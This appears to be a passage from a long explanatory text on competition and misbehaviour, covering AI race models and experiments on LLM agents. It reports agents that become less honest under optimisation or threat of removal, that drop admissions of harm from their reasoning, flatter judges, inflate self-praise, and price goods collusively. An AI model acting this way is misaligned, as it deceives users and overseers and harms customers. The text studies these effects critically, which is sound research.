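The effect also varied widely between designs. The standard deviation of the true effects was about 0.17 to 0.19, roughly twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would make behaviour worse in about seven designs out of ten and better in the rest. Individually, eight of the 45 designs showed at least suggestive evidence of harm and two showed at least suggestive evidence of improvement. Huber and colleagues calculated that one randomly chosen design could easily give any result from −0.48 to 0.31, so a single experiment is weak evidence about competition in general.

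The 45 designs varied in whether winning paid money and in whether bad behaviour helped people win, as the race argument requires. Neither feature clearly changed the size of the effect, although the study had limited power to detect such differences. Most of the designs were contests in which participants competed against strangers for a bonus or a rank, so they don't show how people behave in a market where customers can leave.

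### Competition between governments

Governments compete for businesses and jobs, sometimes by relaxing their rules. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers in other states whatever interest rate its home state allowed. South Dakota abolished its limit on interest rates in 1980, and Citibank moved its credit-card business there from New York. Delaware removed its limits in 1981 and attracted other banks. People across the country then paid rates their own states would have banned, although some may have obtained credit lenders would otherwise have refused them. South Dakota and Delaware gained jobs, while most of the borrowers lived in other states.

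The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. US law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the national ones, and later let other states adopt California's limits. Carmakers didn't want to give up such a large market, so they built cars that met the stricter rules. Several other states then adopted those rules, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national limits, largely following California. Vogel called this the California effect. Companies that already meet a strict standard have less reason to oppose it elsewhere, and may prefer to build one version of a product for everyone.

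The two cases differ in which state's rules applied. A bank followed its home state's rules wherever it lent, so a state could attract banks by having weak rules. A carmaker had to meet the rules of the place where it sold the car, so it couldn't avoid California's limits by moving its factory. Market size also mattered, since a small state with strict limits might have lost its supply of some cars.

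### Racing to build AI

The companies that build AI also compete, and careful testing takes time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

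A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost are equal when

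s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from cutting safety. Greater enmity gives each team more to gain from cutting safety. A larger μ makes the teams safer because capability then matters more than skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when everyone's capability is public. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

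| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous in every row when teams know more about capabilities. Suppose enmity is 1 and everyone knows that the leader's capability is only 0.1 higher than the second team's. The second team would drop all its precautions if that were enough to win, because it regards the leader's success as no better than a disaster. The leader can stay ahead only by cutting its safety to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. If nobody knew the capabilities, neither team would know that the race was so close.

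Complete ignorance is always the safest of the three conditions, but making all capabilities public is sometimes safer than each team knowing only its own. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. Teams that know only their own capability take the most risk when they are weak. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern.

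The percentages depend on how the model defines safety and capability, so they are not forecasts. The model also leaves out customers, who might prefer a safer product, so it describes a contest rather than a market. Its teams cannot inspect one another or make binding agreements. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster is equally bad for every team, including those that lost the race.

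Changing these assumptions can reverse the finding about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities made it harder for the firms to hold back. One plausible reason is that a firm in a long race can risk slowing down only if it can check that its rival has done the same. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's restraint.

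Models also differ on whether the size of a possible disaster would deter racing. Fudenberg and Koh found that a low risk can sustain a perpetual race and a high risk rules it out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. Because the catastrophe would harm winners and losers alike, it cancels out when a developer compares moving first with letting a rival do so. The answer depends on whether a developer's own haste makes disaster more likely. A developer that cares about its own survival has a reason to slow down if that would reduce the risk, but not if the risk is about the same whoever goes first.

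*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer would do better by racing, whatever its rivals did. But racing increases several risks to the racer and makes rivals more likely to race too, so it may not be in a developer's own interest.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they need. The new version lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

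That last condition resembles the excuse in Falk and Szech's market. If a rival has already released a dangerous system, another one may add little risk, just as one trader's refusal saves few mice when others are willing to trade. This reasoning may be correct in a particular case, but if every developer followed it, one careless release could give all the others a reason to lower their safeguards. The clause is evidence that a developer plans for pressure from rivals, but showing that competition has already made OpenAI's models less safe would require comparing its safeguards before and after a rival's release.

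## Does competition make AI agents less honest?

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the race argument's prediction that competing for customers makes AI agents less honest. El and Zou trained two language models to win the approval of simulated shoppers, voters and social-media users. Both models became more persuasive, and most kinds of false or harmful content became more common. Most of the increases were small, though, and the training involved less competition than the title suggests.

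### Training for an audience's votes

The two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, have about 8 billion weights each and are much smaller than the leading commercial models. They wrote sales pitches from Amazon listings for electronics, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to be persuasive but faithful to the source. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people each chose the one they preferred. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played all 20 from short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

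El and Zou trained each model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the version that most of the audience chose and trained the model to produce more text like it. Text feedback also trained the model to predict what each of the 20 people would say about the two versions. The trained model then competed against the original for the audience's votes on new items. Two equally persuasive models would get 50% each.

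| Share of votes won by the trained model | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% |

GPT-4o, a larger model, checked the messages for five kinds of problem. This table shows the share of messages it flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

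| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitch | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populist speech | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
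| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Post encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |
| Social-media disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

"Disinformation" has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o flagged a message if it contained a number that was not in the source. For example, one news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model's post gave the figure as 80. One misleading pitch described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the listing did not give the material. People checked 20 examples of each problem and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of each, except for unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16.

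The relative changes look dramatic partly because the starting rates were low. Each rate comes from 1,024 messages, so the 57% rise in Qwen's misleading pitches means about 15 pitches instead of nine, a gap that could easily be chance. Qwen's social-media disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49, which is very unlikely to be chance. Rates rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, so the small rises together are some evidence of a real increase. The exception was Llama's social-media disinformation, which fell while its posts became more popular.

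The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining results from different trained models. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales, from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama with text feedback. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes from Llama with rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism from Qwen. Only the social-media figures come from a single trained model. El and Zou kept the same pairings in the abstract for ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026. The abstract also reports the gains in percentage points of the vote but the harms as relative changes.

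The amount of harm the training caused depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more votes, often by larger margins. Misleading pitches and populism rose again, by averages of 18% and 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and posts encouraging unsafe acts became slightly rarer.

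### Did false claims win the votes?

The race argument works only if lying helps the liar win, and there is little sign of that in the sales results. Qwen's rate of misleading pitches rose most in relative terms when it won 50.1% of the votes, almost exactly a tie. With the second audience and text feedback, Qwen won 57.8% of the votes, but its rate of misleading pitches rose only from 1.17% to 1.24%.

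A rough calculation puts an upper limit on how much the false claims could have contributed. Text feedback raised Llama's share of the sales vote by 5.9 points, and GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of its pitches as misleading. If each of those pitches won every vote when an honest version would have won half, they would add 1.3 points, so at least 4.6 points must have come from something else. By the same calculation, invented numbers account for at most 2.4 of the 7.5 points gained by Qwen's social-media posts. Both limits assume the check caught most of the false claims, and it may have missed subtler exaggeration.

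Populist language, by contrast, appeared in a quarter or more of the speeches, so it could account for the whole gain in votes, although the experiment does not show that it did. It is also not necessarily dishonest. El and Zou count it as misalignment because it often oversimplifies issues and divides people.

Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. They chose the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. At the rate GPT-4o found, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading, so people probably preferred them for other reasons, possibly better writing. El and Zou suggest that a simulated audience may favour text that resembles its own style, but this would not explain the human preference.

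### What a rival would add

Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), a post on a linguistics blog, connected the paper to Alexander's essay and argued that evolutionary forces apply to AI agents "in exactly the same way" as to people. But the training had no evolving population. Each message's "rival" was another attempt by the same model, and no competitor changed its approach in response. The shoppers could not check the pitches against the listing, and none complained later that, for example, the watch case was not silicone.

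Developers commonly train chatbots in much the same way, by having people compare two answers from one model and reinforcing the one they prefer. As noted earlier, feedback from human evaluators has made AI systems more convincing without making them more accurate. El and Zou's results could therefore be another case of a model learning to produce what its judges prefer, which could also happen at a company with no rivals.

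Researchers could test whether competition itself has an effect by training copies of the same model under different rules, with the same listings and shoppers. Each shopper would rate a single pitch from the first copy, which would train on every pitch rated above a fixed mark. The second would compete against a rival model that was also being trained, and only the winning pitches would be used for training. The third would train on randomly chosen pitches, to show any change caused by fine-tuning itself. The comparison would be fairest when the copies were equally persuasive, since more training of any kind might lead to more false claims.

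The fixed mark matters because a rival can keep raising the standard. Suppose shoppers rate an honest pitch 7 out of 10 and an exaggerated one 8. If the pass mark is 6, both pitches pass, and the model gains nothing by exaggerating. But the honest pitch loses to a rival's exaggerated one. If the rival then exaggerates further and scores 9, the model has to exaggerate more to keep up. The race argument describes this step-by-step pressure, but a seller without rivals could create some of it by training for the highest possible rating. Testing that would require a fourth copy.

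### Memes and the threat of removal

Agents can behave worse under pressure even when they have no competitor. This happened in the main experiment on the meme network built by Sakib and colleagues, described earlier, where ten models each played alone. In each round, an agent read about a real event, chose a meme about it and picked a community to post it in. In the calm version, the agent earned karma. In the survival version, the simulation would remove the agent if it missed a karma target, and the instructions added a history of losses and some blame.

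All ten models chose harmful memes more often in the survival version. The average rise was 14.8 percentage points (95% interval 10.4 to 19.3), from about 43% of choices to 58%. Increases ranged from 7 points for Mistral Small to 26 for Qwen3-235B. The researchers sorted 380 of the harmful choices by hand and judged 152 genuinely harmful and 228 merely edgy, so these percentages include milder content than the label "harmful" suggests.

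The removal rule mattered more than threatening language or a higher target. Harmful choices did not rise steadily as the instructions became longer and more alarming. In a test with three models, a higher target and the removal rule together raised harmful choices by 29 points over the calm version. Adding the history of losses reduced the rise to 14 points, and adding blame left it at 18.

However, the agents' own survival may not have been the reason. In another test, three models advised a client under the same pressure. They recommended harmful memes 9 points more often than they had chosen them when playing for themselves, although most of that increase came from Gemini 3 Flash.

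Harmful memes are a loose measure of honesty, since only some of them contain invented claims. A better measure is whether the agents admitted the harm. They wrote down their reasoning before each choice, and Sakib and colleagues searched it for words such as "offensive" and "backlash". GPT-5.1 used such words before every harmful choice in the calm version, but before only 43% of them in the survival version. The models could recognise the harm outside the game, where they called 81 of 92 memes harmful, but under pressure in the game they acknowledged harm or risk in only 49 of the same memes. The word search is crude and agreed only moderately with the judgments of other language models. Gemma3-27B was also an exception, as its admissions became more common in the survival version.

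### How the payoffs shaped the results

Harmful memes were a bad choice because of rules the designers had set. Each meme has a base score, b. A harmless meme posted in the right community earns 6b. A harmful meme also earns 6b if it stays up, but the simulation removes 30% of them, and each removal costs the agent 4b. On average a harmful meme earns

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

which is half as much. Harmful memes had somewhat higher base scores on average, 850 against 757, but this did not make up the difference. The best harmful meme was worth less than the best harmless one in all 98 events. The agents knew that moderators might remove harmful memes, but not what each kind of meme paid. Sakib and colleagues think the agents expected edgy content to pay, as it often does on real platforms.

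The threat of removal can make a bad bet sensible, but the meme agents' behaviour does not fit this explanation well. Suppose an agent in its last round needs 5,000 karma to survive. A harmless meme with an average base score earns 4,542, so an agent that picks one is certain to fail. An average harmful meme has a 70% chance of earning 5,100. A firm close to bankruptcy may take reckless risks for the same reason. But the meme agents chose harmful memes at the higher rate from the start instead of turning to them as their losses grew. In a tournament, agents with more karma than most of their rivals chose harmful memes about as often as those with less.

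In the tournament, all ten models shared a network and could see each other's karma. Posting in the same community as a rival reduced an agent's earnings.

| Model, in finishing order | Harmful choices alone, calm | Alone, survival version | In the tournament | Final karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 31% | 58% | 22% | 74,309 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39% | 61% | 22% | 71,752 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 44% | 23% | 68,781 |
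| Mistral Large | 38% | 55% | 50% | 54,465 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26% | 45% | 29% | 53,231 |
| Mistral Small | 31% | 38% | 29% | 52,913 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 57% | 63% | 51,886 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 45% | 46% | 50,827 |
| Gemma3-12B | 79% | 90% | 88% | 39,939 |
| Gemma3-27B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 32,465 |

The three models with the fewest harmful choices finished in the top three places, and the two with the most finished last. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the market rewards ethical agents. But this result follows largely from the payoffs, since an agent that often picks memes worth half as much will tend to fall behind. With a removal rate below about 9%, the harmful memes would have been competitive, and with no removals they would have been the better choice in 59 of the 98 events. The agents that chose them might then have won. The models also differed in skill. The two Gemma models were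 among the worst at understanding the events when they played alone, and may have lost karma for that reason.

Across the ten models, harmful choices averaged 46% in the tournament, compared with 43% in the calm solo version and 58% in the survival version. Four models made fewer harmful choices in the tournament than in the calm solo version. The comparison is rough because the tournament had its own rules, but it gives no sign that rivals increased harmful choices the way the survival threat did.

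Sakib and colleagues also found that agents chose harmful memes 63% of the time after the simulation removed one of their posts, and 35% of the time after a round without a removal. They conclude that removing posts does not deter agents from choosing harmful memes. But this gap would appear even if no agent reacted to removals, because the agents that post the most harmful memes also have the most posts removed. Suppose one agent always chooses harmful memes 90% of the time, another always does so 20% of the time, and the simulation removes 30% of harmful posts. The first agent would lose a post in 27% of rounds and the second in 6%, so the first agent would make most of the choices that follow a removal. Harmful memes would then make up 77% of choices after a removal and 51% after a round without one.

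Changing the risk of removal is a better test of deterrence. Raising the risk from 30% to 50% and telling the agents did not reduce the share of harmful choices. In the calm version, that share rose from 30% to 36%, which could be chance. Lowering the risk to 20% had little effect in the calm version, but under the survival threat harmful choices rose by 8 to 17 percentage points in the four models tested. The threatened agents seem to have noticed when harm became less risky, even though a higher risk did not discourage them.

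### A debate that only one agent survives

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared agents in an ordinary discussion with agents competing to survive. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) worked on the same question over several rounds. In each round, they saw everything from earlier rounds and then submitted proposals simultaneously. In the survival version, the agents were also told that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser would be removed from the platform. They were still told that the task was their first priority.

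Another language model scored the proposals for insults, flattery, alarmist language and exaggerated claims about their own quality, and the researchers combined these into an "over-competition" score. They also gave open-ended answers a factuality score between 0 and 1 by checking the claims against web searches. In a third version of the debate, a judge commented on each proposal's correctness, clarity and originality after every round.

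| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Survival debate | Survival debate with fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

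The survival instructions roughly halved the factuality of the essays and cut it by almost two thirds on the research questions. Exaggerated self-praise was the most common kind of bad behaviour. The instructions had a much weaker effect on questions with a definite answer, perhaps because boasting does little to support a wrong answer that others can check. The essay debates also drifted off topic.

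The fair judge reduced the bad behaviour on every task and recovered some of the lost factuality. This fits the part of the race argument about what buyers can see, because a judge who comments on correctness makes it harder to win with an impressive but false answer. But on the hard factual questions, accuracy fell by half after the judge joined. Ma and colleagues suggest that the feedback made the agents converge too soon and discouraged the speculative guesses that these questions required.

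The judge had to be fair for this to work. When it praised or criticised agents according to their identity, they flattered it more. Having the agents vote for the worst proposal also reduced the bad behaviour, and the votes seemed to reflect quality. But in later rounds, as more agents were eliminated, the agents were more aggressive in their votes and tried more often to blame others.

The ordinary debate also had four agents working on the same question, so the comparison tests the effect of the survival instructions, not the presence of other agents. Those instructions said that an evaluator would choose a single winner, and they also threatened agents with removal. The meme experiments suggest that a threat can change an agent's behaviour even without rivals, so the debate can't show how much of the effect came from rivalry. A useful control would be an agent that answers alone and faces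 removal if its answer falls below a fixed standard.

### Which steps of a race the experiments test

A newer study, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, compares the profits, but not the honesty, of 12 models that ran a simulated vending business both alone and against competitors. They made an average profit of $3,076 alone and $1,447 with rivals, and nine of the 12 earned less when they had competition. The researchers classed 12.6% of the emails between competing agents as misaligned, mostly because of false claims, but this rate has no equivalent for agents running the only business, since they have no competitors to email. Agents write to suppliers in both settings, so comparing the honesty of those emails would test whether competition makes agents less honest.

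The race argument requires rivals to compete on a single measure. In each of the three experiments on honesty, agents competed only on votes, karma or the evaluator's choice. The experiments therefore don't show whether a real seller, who also has to deal with refunds, reviews and repeat customers, would face the same pressure.

The argument also requires dishonesty to help agents win. El and Zou's experiment tests this most directly, and the evidence is weak for sales, where honest improvements seem to have won most of the extra votes. The payoffs in the meme network made harm a losing choice, and Ma and colleagues did not test whether an agent that boasted more was more likely to win. The bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) were deceptive by default, before they had any chance to adapt to competition. Explicit permission to deceive led GPT-5 to put more deception into its bids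 but did not improve win rates. In one set of multi-turn bidding contests, some strong models won 80% of the time when the instructions did not mention deception and 66% when the instructions allowed it.

Races also depend on losers disappearing or copying the winners. The survival experiments tested only how agents respond to a threat of removal. El and Zou's training comes closer, because it reinforced the winning messages, but it did so within a single model. Testing the whole argument would require letting a dishonest seller take customers from an honest one, then seeing whether the honest seller starts to lie or goes out of business.

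## AI sellers that collude, and AI sellers that undercut

Customers can see a price even when they can't tell whether a sales pitch is honest, so competition ought to serve them best on price. In experiments, some AI sellers hold prices near the level a monopolist would choose, some compete much as textbooks predict, and some cut prices until most of them are bankrupt.

### Price competition and the collusion index

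In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand worked out what happens when sellers of the same good compete on price. Suppose the two vending-machine owners can now set prices in steps of 10p. A drink still costs £1 to stock, and 100 customers a day still buy from the cheaper machine. If both charge £3, each earns £100 a day, but an owner who drops to £2.90 earns £190. The other then gains by dropping to £2.80, and so on. The undercutting stops at £1.20, because each owner earns £10 at that price and would earn no more by cutting to £1.10. If they could change prices by a penny, it would stop at £1.02. In theory, two sellers are enough to bring the price down almost to cost.

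Most experiments use a softer version, in which the products differ slightly and a cheaper seller wins only some of its rival's customers. In the standard two-seller market, each unit costs the seller $1 to supply, competing sellers would charge about $1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92. If one seller cuts its price from $1.47 to $1.37 while the other stays at $1.47, its share of potential customers rises from 47% to 57%, but its profit falls slightly. Neither seller gains by changing its price alone, so $1.47 is the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

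Researchers usually measure collusion by profit:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In this market, each seller earns about 22 cents per potential customer at the competitive price and 34 cents at the monopoly price. The index is 0 at competitive profit and 1 at monopoly profit, so a seller earning 28 cents has an index of 0.5. A negative index is ambiguous, because sellers can earn less than the competitive profit by charging too little or by charging so much that customers don't buy.

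### What a price war has to threaten

The threat of a price war can keep both vending-machine owners at £3, but only if they care enough about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of £1 received tomorrow. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the smallest δ at which the threat is enough.

In the two-price version of the game, a cut gains an owner £50 once and then costs £25 a day. Today, those losses are worth 25δ/(1 − δ). Staying at £3 pays if this is at least £50, which requires δ to be at least 2/3. In general, the threshold is

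(profit from cutting − profit from holding) ÷ (profit from cutting − profit in a price war)

A firm that sets prices daily values a pound earned tomorrow almost as much as one earned today, so it passes this test easily. But by the same reasoning, both owners could charge £2.50 forever, since neither would gain by raising its price alone. The theory of repeated games shows that high prices are possible, but not whether sellers will reach them.

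The threshold rises when cheating is harder to detect. If the other owner has only a one-in-five chance of noticing a price cut, δ must be at least 0.91. The threshold also rises with the number of sellers, because each gets a smaller share of the high-price profit. With five machines splitting the 100 customers, holding at £3 earns each owner £40 and undercutting still earns £150, so the threshold is 0.92.

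### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would find high prices on their own. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each row stands for the prices both sellers charged in the last round, and each column is a price the program could charge next. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. After each round, the program adjusts one cell towards the profit it just earned plus the discounted value of its best next price. It starts by choosing prices at random and gradually relies more on its estimates.

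The programs had no information about the market and could not communicate. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, their average collusion index was between 0.7 and 0.9. They learned slowly, taking 850,000 rounds on average to settle at the middle setting, or about 19 months if they changed prices every minute.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because economists usually use the word only for sellers who keep prices up by punishing cuts and rewarding restraint. Calvano and colleagues looked for this behavior in pricing programs. When one program cut its price, the other responded with lower prices for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Programs without memory, which cannot punish, priced close to the competitive level, as did short-sighted ones. With δ at 0.35, the index was 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from the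 coarse price steps. In about half the sessions at one typical setting, each program's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's.

Other researchers dispute how far such results show collusion rather than poor learning. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews this debate. Abada and Lambin, and den Boer and colleagues, showed that programs that experiment too little can end up at prices that only look collusive. Asker and colleagues found that prices depend on whether a program also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices.

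Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, analysed sellers who estimate demand from their own prices and sales and ignore their rival's prices. In one of their simulated markets, a seller loses one unit of sales for every $1 it adds to its own price and gains 0.4 units for every $1 its rival adds. If the two prices happen to rise and fall together, each seller sees its sales drop by only 0.6 units per $1, so it underestimates how much raising its own price reduces sales. Each seller then estimates that its best price is $2.08, which is what a monopolist would charge, compared with a competitive price of $1.56.

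In three simulations of that market, prices ended near the competitive level once, near the monopoly level once, and at no clear level once. No seller was punishing another. Wu and Zeevi proved that prices become competitive if the sellers keep experimenting, and that a seller who tracks its rival's prices earns more than one who ignores them. High prices caused by ignoring a rival's prices should therefore fade as firms buy better software, but high prices sustained by retaliation would not, because a well-informed seller has a reason to keep them up.

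Prices also depend on the learning method. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports results for pairings of seven other learning programs in a market for identical goods, each run for 10 million rounds. In 25 of the 28 pairings, prices ended close to cost.

Lee cites a field study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In local markets with only two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is consistent with collusion between the programs, but it doesn't show how the software kept margins up.

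### Language models told to maximise profit

Language models need no such training period, because their general training already covers a great deal about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran two GPT-4 agents for 300 rounds at a time in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw up to 100 past rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, and kept notes for itself. Nobody told the agents that the other seller was a program, and they could communicate only through prices.

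Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority, but the first repeated that point, while the second added that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the first set said that lower prices sell more, so the reminder in the second set changed what agents paid attention to rather than what they knew.

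To find out why the agents kept prices high, the researchers searched the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then restarted the simulations from an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, and let it choose again. This raised its price by about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Inserting a plan to undercut lowered prices by about the same amount. Each swap also erased the agent's other notes, but the inserted content must have mattered, because the two insertions moved prices in opposite directions.

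The agents retaliated only weakly. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, they cut theirs in the next round by an average of about 1 cent under the first set of instructions and about a fifth of a cent under the second. The expectation of a price war may have done more to keep prices up than actual retaliation.

Fish and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. They also asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a shopkeeper into collusion, and its answer was no. A shopkeeper who asked the same question in good faith could be reassured and still end up charging collusive prices.

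### Different models in the same market

Real competitors may buy their pricing software from different companies. Lee tested this in markets with four sellers, using the cheapest current models from four developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash). In these markets, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. Lee ran each kind of market 20 times for 200 rounds, and the figures below come from the last 50 rounds.

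| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 of 20 |
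| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers had the lowest index and the highest prices. Their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left, which was bad for sellers and customers alike, so the low index was not a sign of competition. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at $3.00, the price every seller happened to open with, and each seller there earned less than half of what it would have earned under ordinary competition. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable, cooperative equilibrium.

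Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one seller of each kind was more competitive than the single-model average. But adding Gemini, which set the highest opening prices, tended to raise prices, and pairing it with Claude produced the most collusive market. No particular mixture had a statistically significant effect once Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, so the pattern is only suggestive.

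The threat of a price war doesn't explain these prices well. After round 30, Gemini sellers who had just been undercut lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. They had mostly stopped adjusting their prices. In markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79, and DeepSeek earned more in most runs.

That makes the high prices fragile. According to Lee, a single seller that cuts its price to $1.50 while three rivals stay at the monopoly price raises its profit by about 70%. A firm that bought slightly better software could do this, and sellers that don't respond to cuts could not stop it.

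### Patience, information and the number of sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested their theory with agents running on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They varied an agent's patience by putting a discount factor of 0.95 or 0 in its instructions, and varied its information by showing or hiding the rival's past prices. Each condition had 10 runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price |
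|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without the rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% |
| One large model, one smaller, both patient | $1.78 | 21% |

The effects mostly go in the direction the theory predicts, but their sizes don't match it. A seller who cares only about today should never keep its price high, yet the mixed pair still charged 10% more than the competitive price. The agents seem to have followed the instruction about patience only loosely.

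The drop in prices with four and five sellers is also smaller than it looks. Keppo and colleagues compared every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. With four sellers it is $1.33, so prices were about 23% above it. With five, the same formula gives about $1.31, so prices were still about 15% above the competitive level, although they never settled.

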